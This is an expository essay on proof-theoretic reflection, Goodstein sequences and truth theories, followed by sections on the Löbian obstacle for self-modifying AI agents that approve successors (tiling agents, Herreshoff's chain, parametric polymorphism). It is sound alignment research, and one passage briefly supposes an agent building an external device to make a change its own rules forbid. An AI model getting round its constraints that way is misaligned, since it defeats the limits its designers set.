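Let T+1 be the theory T together with all instances of uniform reflection for T. T+2 adds uniform reflection for T+1, and so on for each number n. T+ω has the axioms of all the theories T+n, and T+(ω+1) adds uniform reflection for T+ω. If T is sound, so is T+1, because its new axioms are true whenever T's theorems are, and the same reasoning applies to every later stage. Each stage is strictly stronger than the one before, by the second incompleteness theorem.

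The labels are ordinals, which continue the ordinary numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on to ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. The limit of the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is an ordinal called ε₀ (epsilon-zero). One fact about ordinals matters here: no sequence of them goes down forever. A step down from ω, for instance, lands on an ordinary number n, and from there at most n steps remain. So a program that hands over only to theories lower in this series, whose soundness it can prove, runs out of levels after finitely many handovers. (Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh have proved limits on other descending chains of theories.)

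The stages also measure the strength of truth theories. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) notes that CT⁻ with global reflection has exactly the arithmetical theorems of PA+ω. It proves all of these theorems because, if all theorems of PA are true, then so is every instance of uniform reflection for PA. Logic preserves truth, so all theorems of PA+1 are true, and the argument repeats for PA+2 and each later finite stage. The strength of global reflection depends on the axioms for Tr. With biconditionals alone, it adds only about as much as local or uniform reflection.

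### Goodstein sequences

Some of the new theorems are about numbers rather than proofs. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, and their exponents too. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The result is written the same way in base 3, then the next step replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, or 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in base 3. The next three steps give 41, 60 and 83. This sequence takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps to reach 0, while the sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

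Goodstein's proof replaces the base with ω at every stage. Then 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it. A sequence that never reached 0 would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

Let φ(n) be the formula "the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0". PA proves φ(n) for each particular n, and it also proves ∀n □φ(n), which says that PA has such a proof for every n. The ordinals in the sequence from n all lie below some tower of ω's. For each height of tower, PA can prove that no sequence of this kind descends forever below it, though higher towers require more complex induction formulas. PA can also verify that this method works for every height. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove ∀n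 φ(n), which is Goodstein's theorem.

PA+1 proves it in one step, because uniform reflection includes the instance ∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)). Local reflection for the sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … would add nothing, since PA already proves each of them. Halbach (2026) points out in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that uniform reflection over PA amounts to the principle that if PA proves every instance of a formula, then the formula holds of every number.

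### Does iteration reach every truth?

Every theory in the series must have axioms that a machine can recognise. For T+ω and each later limit, this requires a program that lists the earlier stages. Different programs can present the same ordinal, and the theorems of T+α depend on the program as well as on α.

Alan Turing discovered in 1939 that what iterated local reflection proves depends heavily on the program used to present the ordinal. For any true sentence φ of the form "every number passes a certain finite check", some presentation of the ordinal ω+1 gives a theory that proves φ, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) recount in *Feferman's completeness theorem*.

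The trick is to build φ into the program. Let the program list the stages 0, 1, 2, …, and before each new entry let it check one more number. If a number ever fails, the program lists the stage ω+1 itself. (A version of the diagonal lemma lets a program refer to its own code.) Let V be the theory that collects everything at the listed stages, and let V* be V with reflection for V, which is the theory at stage ω+1. V* can then prove φ as follows:

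1. Suppose that φ is false, so that some number fails the check. Then the program lists stage ω+1, and V includes the axioms of V*.
2. V therefore proves its own consistency, since reflection for V is among those axioms.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, V is inconsistent.
4. But V* proves that V is consistent, so φ is true.

If φ is true, the program lists only 0, 1, 2, … and V* is sound. But nobody learns from this proof that φ is true, because we can know that the program presents ω+1, and therefore that V* is trustworthy, only if we already know that no number fails the check.

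Turing conjectured that his progressions would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962, Solomon Feferman refuted this for local reflection and proved it for uniform reflection. With uniform reflection, for every true arithmetical sentence φ there is a presentation of some ordinal α such that PA+α, built along that presentation, proves φ. His proof needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). It used iterated reflection to imitate a rule that infers ∀x φ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …, as *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains.

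Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler proof and sharper bounds. A Πₖ sentence has k alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for all", followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. Each true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence can be proved by iterating reflection along some computable ordering of type ωⁿ + 1. Orderings of type ωⁿ or less are not enough to prove even all true Π₂ₙ sentences. With the ordinal notations that Feferman used, every arithmetical truth is provable at some stage below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works.

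Their proof also starts from a presentation made to fit φ, an ordering L computed from φ. L has type ωⁿ if φ is true, but if φ is false it contains a copy of the rational numbers and so has infinite descending sequences. PA proves φ once it has induction along L, which iterated reflection supplies. If the theory at some stage proves induction up to each earlier point separately, reflection for that theory turns "provable for each earlier point" into "true for all earlier points", which gives induction up to the stage itself. Löb's theorem lets PA establish this for all stages at once.

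No single presentation proves all arithmetical truths, because each stage has checkable axioms and so is incomplete. There are infinite paths through the notations along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path is definable even by a formula that starts with "there is a set of numbers such that" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers, so nobody has a procedure for following one. Along the natural presentations of ordinals, which do not have particular sentences built into them, the number of iterations needed does reflect a theory's strength.

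### Truth for sentences that mention truth

CT's truth predicate Tr applies only to sentences of arithmetic, so CT cannot use it to express its own soundness. Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of truth predicates, in which Tr₀ applies to sentences of arithmetic, Tr₁ to sentences that may also contain Tr₀, and so on, with compositional clauses and induction at each level. The theory at each new level can prove the soundness of the theory below it, but no theory in the hierarchy has a truth predicate for its own full language.

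Two natural axioms for a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, are Tr(¬A) ↔ ¬Tr(A) and Tr(Tr(A)) ↔ Tr(A), for every sentence A. These axioms contradict each other, so a consistent theory must give up one of them. To derive the contradiction, let L be a liar sentence that is literally the sentence ¬Tr(L). Then Tr(L) is the same sentence as Tr(¬Tr(L)), which is equivalent to ¬Tr(Tr(L)) by the first axiom, and hence to ¬Tr(L) by the second.

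Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory FS (1987) keeps the axiom for negation and extends all the clauses of CT to sentences containing Tr. Instead of the axiom Tr(Tr(A)) ↔ Tr(A), it has two rules, which allow Tr(φ) to be inferred from a theorem φ, and φ from a theorem Tr(φ). FS therefore proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true. It can define every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy but no infinite one. All its theorems about numbers are correct.

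The Kripke–Feferman theory KF keeps Tr(Tr(A)) ↔ Tr(A) and gives up the axiom for negation. It is based on Saul Kripke's construction, which assigns truth in stages. The true equations come first, compound sentences become true as their parts do, Tr(A) becomes true once A is true, and ¬Tr(A) becomes true once ¬A is true. The liar sentence and its negation never become true. KF's axioms follow these stages and treat the negation of each kind of sentence separately. KF recovers the levels of Tarski's hierarchy for all ordinals below ε₀, so it is far stronger than FS.

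However, the sentences KF proves do not match the sentences it proves true. One of its axioms is Tr(¬Tr(A)) ↔ Tr(¬A), so for the liar sentence L it proves Tr(L) ↔ Tr(¬L). A common version of KF adds an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. That version proves ¬Tr(L), which is L itself, so it proves L and also proves that L is not true. Adding the rule that infers Tr(φ) from φ would therefore make it inconsistent.

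FS has a defect of a different kind, which Vann McGee discovered in 1985. Write Trⁿ(A) for A with n truth predicates in front. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γ equivalent to "not all of Tr(γ), Tr²(γ), Tr³(γ), … hold". Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of the argument. Let Ω stand for the claim that all of these sentences hold, so that γ ↔ ¬Ω. Then FS proves:

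1. Tr(γ) → Tr(¬Ω), because γ and ¬Ω are provably equivalent.
2. Tr(γ) → ¬Tr(Ω), by the axiom for negation.
3. Ω → Tr(Ω). If Trⁿ(γ) holds for every n from 1 on, then so does Tr(Trⁿ(γ)), since that is Trⁿ⁺¹(γ). The clause for "for all" then makes Ω true.
4. Tr(γ) → ¬Ω, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬Ω, because Ω includes Tr(γ), and by line 4 Tr(γ) rules out Ω.
6. γ, from line 5.

From γ, the rule gives Tr(γ), then Tr²(γ), then Tr³(γ), and so on. FS proves each of these sentences and also proves that not all of them hold. This is ω-inconsistency, the defect seen earlier in the theory "PA is inconsistent". FS is still consistent, but no structure with only the ordinary numbers satisfies it. The argument does not use the rule from Tr(φ) back to φ, and *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) states the result for a theory without that rule. Stern shows that McGee's theorem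 follows from Löb's. If one may infer a general claim from all its instances, then "true under any number of truth predicates" satisfies D1, D2 and D3, the conditions for Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem applies to KF and FS as it does to PA, so neither proves local reflection for itself. Because their truth predicates cover all sentences, both can express global reflection for themselves, but both can also refute it. The version of KF without contradictory truths proves that L is one of its theorems and that L is not true. FS proves that every sentence Trⁿ(γ) is a theorem of FS, and if all theorems of FS were true, Ω would follow.

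Adding uniform reflection to KF from outside gives a consistent theory, KF+1, because Kripke's construction provides a model of KF with only the ordinary numbers. Adding it to FS gives an inconsistent theory, FS+1, because FS proves that each Trⁿ(γ) is provable, and uniform reflection then yields Ω.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Feferman wrote in 1991 that the acceptability of the stronger systems generated by reflection is implicit in accepting the starting theory. The derivation of uniform reflection by Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, mentioned earlier, starts from two conditions. The first is that two sets of axioms carry the same commitments if they provably imply each other. The second is that if a weak theory can verify that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, then anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the claim that the formula holds for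 every number.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* outlines the derivation, which starts with a formula φ(x) and adds to PA's axioms every sentence of the form "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". PA already proves these sentences, which are cases of explicit reflection, so adding them does not change the person's commitments. The new axioms include every instance of uniform reflection for φ, so by the second condition, the person is also committed to the general claim. Critics will scrutinize that condition because it lets someone pass from all instances to a general statement. Although the condition applies only to axioms, this is the kind of step that uniform reflection adds to PA.

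Halbach argues that commitment to reflection can lead from a reasonable theory to a contradiction. He starts with PA with full induction and the compositional clauses for all sentences, including those that contain Tr, but without FS's rules. This theory is conservative over PA and ω-consistent, and it is the natural setting for proving that logic preserves truth. He then adds global reflection for this theory, then for the resulting theory, and so on. The arithmetical theorems of every finite stage are correct, but the union of the stages is ω-inconsistent, by McGee's argument, and adding global reflection for the union produces a contradiction.

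Typed truth predicates do not remove the problem. Halbach's other example is an infinite hierarchy of truth predicates that reverses the usual order, so that Tr₀ applies to sentences containing Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on, and Tr₁ to sentences containing only Tr₂ and later predicates. All the theory's arithmetical theorems are correct, yet adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent. A defender of implicit commitment could exclude such theories as unreasonable, as PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" certainly is, but would then need a test for reasonable theories that people can apply before they reflect. Soundness cannot be that test, because reflection was supposed to tell them whether a theory is sound.

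Other objections come from people whose reasons for accepting a theory don't support anything stronger. Nicolai and Piazza's *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* gives William Tait's finitism as an example. On this view, primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA, is self-justifying, and principles that go beyond it are doubtful. Nicolai and Piazza respond that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core, such as the claim that its axioms are true, but that whether they are also committed to reflection depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. The results about CT⁻ support this division, because adding the claim that PA's axioms are true to the compositional clauses doesn't make any new theorem about numbers provable.

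A person can also use a theory without believing all of it. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* examines William Reinhardt's approach to KF, which treats the theory as a tool for finding which sentences are true. Someone who uses KF this way relies on theorems of the form Tr(φ) and can ignore KF's proof of the liar sentence.

Halbach suspects that there is no implicit commitment. On his account, people who accept a theory readily accept a theory of truth for it too, construct an informal proof of soundness, and then forget what they added. For PA, CT makes these additions explicit as the clauses for Tr and induction for formulas that contain Tr. Someone can consistently accept PA without accepting either.

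## Why does this stop an agent from approving a successor that reasons as it does?

Löb's theorem is about a theory and its own proofs. It becomes a problem about action when an agent may do only what it has proved safe, and one of the things it can do is build another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), a tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Seeking Collaborators* says that a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

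### The parent's argument

The agent has a theory T, a goal G and a harmless default N, in which nothing important happens. Safe(b) is the sentence "if action b takes place, then G or N holds". The agent takes an action b only after proving Safe(b) in T.

Building a successor is an action like any other, and so the same rule applies to it. Suppose the parent is considering a successor S with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. It must prove in T that building S leads to G or N. It could do this by working out exactly what S will do, but then it would have no need of S, whose purpose is to find plans that the parent has not found. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to the paper, calls this the Vingean principle: the parent may prove general statements about all of S's actions but should not have to predict any particular one. The natural argument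 respects the principle:

1. S takes an action b only after checking a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. So for every action b, if S takes b, then □Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So for every action b, if S takes b, then G or N holds.
5. If S takes no action, N holds.
6. S either takes some action or takes none, so building S leads to G or N.

The parent can prove lines 1, 2 and 5 by inspecting S's program and its surroundings, and lines 4 and 6 are simple logic. Line 3 needs S's reasoning to be sound, and is a case of uniform reflection for T. T can prove that if it proves ∀b Safe(b), then it proves Safe(b) for each b. So if T proved line 3, it would also prove □∀b Safe(b) → ∀b Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ∀b Safe(b).

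So T proves line 3 only if it can already prove, without relying on S's proofs, that every action S might take is safe. To do that, the parent must either show that none of S's options can do harm or work out which ones S will choose. In either case, S's proof checking adds nothing to the parent's case for approving it, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The parent could accept any particular proof that S showed it, because T proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each number m. But the parent has to decide whether to build S before S has found any proofs.

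The obstacle also arises for agents that compare expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal that is either achieved or not. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback action.

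A parent of this kind can prove that its successor will either take the successor's fallback action or have a proof that some other action is at least as good. The parent again needs reflection to conclude from the existence of that proof that the other action is at least as good. If T had reflection for itself, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that the fallback would then be the worst possible policy.

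They also treat "change nothing" as the choice of an identical successor. This causes a further problem for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. The proof has to show that the unchanged program would do worse. But T cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if T is inconsistent, the unchanged program can verify any policy, including the best one. T therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

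### Two registers

A small puzzle shows what the parent can and cannot conclude. Two registers, or memory cells, each hold a number. The numbers should add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A correct pair earns 20 dollars, leaving the registers alone earns nothing, and a wrong pair costs 1,000 dollars.

The parent can check any given pair itself. The numbers 2 and 6 are correct, while 3 and 5 have the right sum but the wrong product, 15. Suppose the parent instead considers building a successor that will search for a pair and write it only after proving in T that the pair is correct. Let R(x, y) stand for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". The parent can prove that if the successor writes x and y, then □R(x, y), but it cannot conclude R(x, y). T cannot prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot rule out that T is inconsistent, in which case the successor might find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, write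 3 and 5, and lose 1,000 dollars.

Löb's theorem also settles which pairs the parent can trust the successor about. T proves □R(2, 6) → R(2, 6), because it proves R(2, 6). It does not prove □R(3, 5) → R(3, 5). Since T refutes R(3, 5), that implication amounts to the claim that T does not prove R(3, 5), which is true only if T is consistent. The parent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs about 2 and 6, in either order, and about no other pair. It has to solve the puzzle itself to find out which pairs these are.

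An agent that weighed probabilities would probably build the successor anyway. With these payoffs, building it is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong pair is below about 2 percent (20 in 1,020), and few people doubt T that much. But the agent in the model acts only on proof, so it leaves the registers alone and gives up the 20 dollars.

In this example, the parent can avoid the problem by building a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them. T can prove that such a program writes only correct pairs, because this is a claim about a calculation and not about what T proves. But this method works only when a short calculation can check the goal. No such calculation can establish that a program will never damage the machine it runs on. A successor that has to decide such questions needs proofs, and the parent needs a reason to believe their conclusions.

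### A finite supply of trust

The parent can take the missing step if the successor uses a different theory T′ for which T proves reflection. T′ must then be strictly weaker than T. If T′ proves φ, then T proves that φ is provable in T′ and, by reflection, proves φ itself. T therefore proves everything that T′ does. T also proves that T′ is consistent, which T′ itself does not prove.

This argument needs reflection for all sentences. A commenter on the online announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* pointed out that one theory can prove another consistent without being stronger overall. For example, Gentzen proved PA consistent using a theory that neither contains PA nor is contained in it. But consistency alone does not assure the parent that the successor's plans will reach their goal.

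In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses ZFC and cannot approve another rewrite in this way.

Starting higher in the series T+α only delays the end of the descent, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The *Walkthrough* compares this diminishing trust to a telomere, the end of a chromosome, which shortens as cells divide.

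An agent that corrects only one line of its program must move to a weaker theory, just as it would after a complete redesign, and each move leaves fewer moves available for later changes. The weaker theory also proves fewer facts about the world. For example, a successor that uses PA instead of PA+1 cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

A parent choosing what to build has to trust a reasoner that comes after it. The problem would be easy if agents only had to trust their predecessors. A comment on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* notes that each new reasoner could then take as an axiom that the one before it is right. The theories would get stronger with each generation, and the chain could go on without end.

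### What happens if the agent simply assumes the step

The designers might add line 3 to T as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets them write an axiom about provability in the theory that contains it. By Löb's theorem the resulting theory is inconsistent, but this does not show what the agent would do wrong. Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the mistake is easy to see.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not mind when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will be in the same situation at the next moment. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have such a proof. If it trusts that proof, the button will be pressed eventually in both cases, so it waits. At the next moment it reasons in the same way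 and waits again, and it never presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom cannot complete the argument, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable. It therefore takes its fallback action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle protects it from this mistake. A good solution must let an agent trust its successors without letting each of them leave the work to the next.

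### Four demands on a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four requirements for a better theory. The first is indefinite tiling, which means that an agent should be able to approve successors of its own design for any number of generations without the strength of their theories falling below some fixed level. The other three apply even to an agent that never builds a successor.

Naturalistic trust means relying on another reasoner in the agent's surroundings. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. M may act once it has established the sentence A, and the assistant reports that it has proved A in M's own theory. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in that theory, but it can conclude only □A, that A is provable, and not A itself. It has to ask for the whole proof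 and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof is valid. One reader of the tiling paper suggested that indefinite tiling is only a special case of naturalistic trust, since a successor is another physical system that reasons in T.

Reflective trust means an agent can rely on its own ability to prove something. An agent M may have a short proof that a certain program would print a proof of A, even though the printed proof would be too long for any machine to produce. Without reflective trust, M knows that A is provable but cannot act on A.

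*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* points out that a small change to M's instructions deals with both cases. Whenever a proof of A would permit an action, M may also act on a proof of □A. The change does not help a parent with line 3 of its argument, because the parent has not proved □Safe(b) for any action b, only that □Safe(b) will hold if the successor takes b.

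The remaining demand is reflectively coherent quantified belief. If an agent proves that the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2), … are all provable, it should be able to conclude ∀n A(n). An agent may need this when its condition for acting is general, such as "this machine is safe at every moment n".

Weaver proves that no consistent theory T with checkable axioms that contains PA can infer ∀n A(n) from ∀n □A(n) for every formula A. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of ⊥". As we saw for PA, T proves ∀n □A(n), so if it could infer ∀n A(n), it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible for such a theory. Weaver still thinks it reasonable to make the weaker demand that an agent may act on ∀n □A(n) wherever it may act on ∀n A(n), even though it cannot infer the second from the first. Permission to act on □∀n A(n) would not be enough, because T may not prove □∀n A(n) either.

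He adds a case that he calls disjunctive trust and credits to Cameron Freer. It concerns theorems of the form A ∨ □A, from which, as we saw, T cannot in general infer A. Even if M is allowed to act on a proof of A, of □A, of □□A and so on, a proof of A ∨ □A does not permit the action, because M might not have proved either alternative.

Telling M to ignore all boxes would be dangerous. PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, meaning that if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Deleting the two boxes shown here leaves Con(PA) → ⊥, which is false. Weaver's own solution replaces provability with a notion of assertibility that obeys a weaker logic.

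### Repairs that fail

The *Walkthrough* explains why three attempts to avoid reflection fail. Each attempt changes the condition under which agents act.

One attempt lets the condition refer to itself. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ with

ψ(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b)),

and the agent takes b when it has proved ψ(b). The intention is that an action should be either safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on, with actual safety always at the bottom. A parent could then approve its successor easily, because □ψ(b) implies ψ(b) by definition. But this is exactly the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves ψ(b) for every action b, whether or not it is safe. The formula behaves like Henkin's sentence, which is provable because it is equivalent to its own provability. The agent would approve anything.

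Another attempt to avoid Löb's theorem uses an infinite list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which has reflection for the next theory, but not for itself, as an axiom. Every theory in such a list is inconsistent. Given a proof of ⊥ in T₀, raising every index in it by one produces a proof of ⊥ in T₁, because this turns the axioms of T₀ into axioms of T₁ and leaves the rest of the reasoning intact. T₀ can verify that this always works, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then so is T₁. By its reflection axiom for T₁, it also proves that T₁ is consistent. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory in the list.

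The third attempt lets the agent act on nested claims of provability. If a successor may act on a proof of Safe(b), the parent knows only □Safe(b) about the successor's actions, so the parent should be allowed to act on that. The parent's own parent would then need □□Safe(b). No fixed number of boxes lets all generations follow the same rule, so the designer allows any number:

there is a number k such that Safe(b) holds with k boxes in front.

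We call this condition C(b). If the successor acts only after proving C(b), the parent can prove that □C(b) will hold for whatever the successor does, but its own condition requires C(b). Knowing a particular k for which T proves Safe(b) with k boxes would be enough, since the parent could then add one more box. But the parent knows only that T proves some such k exists, and T cannot conclude from this that one does. That step would require □C(b) → C(b), which is again an instance of reflection.

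One alternative avoids the obstacle but requires a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. The agent's actions in the outside world must meet one condition, which is that they achieve the goal, and its changes to itself must meet another. It may change itself if the changed agent will act only on proofs that these same two conditions are met. A parent can establish this by reading the successor's program, without showing that the successor's proofs are right.

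But a real agent is part of the world, and the *Walkthrough* mentions installing a new processor as an action that crosses the boundary. An agent whose rules forbid an internal change might also build an external device that makes the change for it. The condition for internal changes also doesn't ensure progress, since an agent could meet it by rewriting itself forever.

### Belief outside the theory

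The agent's logic, T, cannot prove its own soundness, but *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent could not confidently use T unless it already believed, outside T, that T was sound. This belief covers any proof in T, whoever found it, so the agent can trust another agent's proofs as readily as its own.

This works for an assistant that only proves theorems in T. It is less helpful for a successor of the same design, which also acts on its belief that T is sound. The successor therefore relies on a larger theory, T plus the soundness of T, while the parent's belief covers only T. If the parent extends its belief to the larger theory, the successor will too, and will then rely on a still larger theory that the parent's belief doesn't cover. Leaving the belief unformalised makes the difficulty harder to state, but the designer still has to specify which of the successor's conclusions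 the parent may rely on.

### What the model is for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff meant the model as a first step toward describing a decision rule that reproduces itself stably, not as a design for an AI. They stated a simple version precisely enough that readers could see it fail. The announcement of their paper describes its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In the discussion that followed, someone replying on behalf of the paper rejected the readings that this difficulty will block AI and that the formalism would suit a real one.

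The announcement compares this to chess. Someone who could not describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game and have no hope of building a machine that plays well in practice, although such a method is still a long way from that machine. The announcement adds that nobody can be certain that self-modifying AI is analogous.

It also explains the choice of proof over testing. If each self-modification carries an independent risk of disaster, the risks accumulate. With a risk of one in a thousand per change, the chance of getting through a thousand changes without disaster is only about 37 percent. A proof's conclusion is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a longer series of proofs adds no significant risk. One commenter replied that statistical methods can also give extremely small bounds on the probability of failure,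 and asked why these would not be enough.

Later work has moved towards agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he gave no positive result about tiling. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

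## Can an unending line of successors keep the same mathematical strength?

An agent that works in PA+7 can hand over to one that works in PA+6, and after seven handovers the line reaches PA. But a line of theories need not follow that series. Marcello Herreshoff found an infinite sequence in which each theory contains all of PA and proves reflection for the next. As we saw, such a sequence is inconsistent if it uses plain reflection axioms, so Herreshoff made each axiom conditional. PA can prove that the condition holds for any particular theory in the sequence, but not that it holds for all of them.

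### Herreshoff's descending theories

Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Hₙ₊₁. If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n by calculation. Hₙ therefore proves ψ(n), and with it uniform reflection for Hₙ₊₁. An agent that uses H₀ can approve a successor that uses H₁, which can approve one that uses H₂, and so on without end.

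The definition looks circular because H₀ refers to H₁, H₁ refers to H₂, and so on without end. The diagonal lemma deals with this by supplying one formula with two variables that expresses "x is an axiom of Hₙ". Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives an argument, mostly by Will Sawin, that each definition of this kind fits exactly one sequence of theories. Albert Visser built a very similar sequence in 1988, before the work on agents, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) recount in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*.

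The contradiction in the plain version came from raising every index in a proof by one. Here, that would turn a line ψ(5) into ψ(6), so PA would have to prove that ψ(n) implies ψ(n+1) for every n. By induction, PA would then prove ∀n ψ(n), which means that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA cannot prove this.

So this argument does not produce a contradiction. To show that no other argument does, we work in ZFC, which can define a Tarskian truth predicate for sentences of arithmetic.

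1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let k be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(k) is false.
2. The axioms that Hₖ adds to PA are therefore all true, since each begins with "if ψ(k)". If Hₖ proved a false sentence, the proof would have a first false line. That line could not be an axiom, and it could not follow from the earlier lines either, because they are all true. So Hₖ is sound.
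3. Reflection for Hₖ is then true, so the axioms of Hₖ₋₁ are true, and by the same argument Hₖ₋₁ is sound. After k steps of this kind we reach H₀.
4. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent.
5. Now leave ZFC, and suppose that H₀ is inconsistent. A finite calculation confirms this, so ZFC proves it. By line 4, ZFC then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC is inconsistent.

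If ZFC is consistent, so is H₀. All the later theories are then consistent too, because each Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent, and a consistent extension of PA proves only true consistency claims.

### The price of Herreshoff's chain

The argument shows that H₀ is sound if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, H₀ is consistent but not sound. Write A for ∀n ψ(n), and let σ be the sentence "for every x, Hₓ proves ¬A". Löb's theorem shows that PA proves σ:

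1. Suppose that PA proves σ. Every Hₓ contains PA, so every Hₓ proves that Hₓ₊₁ proves ¬A.
2. Inside Hₓ, assume A. Then ψ(x) holds, so Hₓ can use reflection for Hₓ₊₁, and ¬A follows from line 1.
3. So Hₓ proves A → ¬A, and hence ¬A. This holds for every x, which is what σ states.

PA can carry out these three steps, so it proves □σ → σ, and by Löb's theorem it proves σ. Since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Every theory also proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. The theories are therefore ω-inconsistent, and all their models are nonstandard.

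An agent that uses H₀ can prove that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will end, and might reasonably wait for the result. It is also subject to the procrastination paradox. Reflection for Hₙ₊₁ lets each agent trust its successor's proof that someone will press the button later, so every agent waits.

The theories remain reliable for goals of the form "this never happens", because consistency is enough for such goals. Full uniform reflection is stronger than these goals require, and its extra claims make the theories false.

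### One theory with an unknown number

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism gives every agent in the line the same theory. (In programming, the name refers to code that works unchanged for any choice of type.) The language gains a constant κ (kappa), which stands for some unspecified number. The theory T_κ has the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain κ, and for each formula φ(x, κ) it has the axiom

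κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)),

where □ stands for provability in T_κ itself. From a proof about κ, the theory may draw only the corresponding conclusion about κ − 1.

These axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ is 0, they are true because κ > 0 is false. Suppose they are true when κ is k. Logic preserves truth, so everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, each axiom means that if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, k) holds, which we have just shown.

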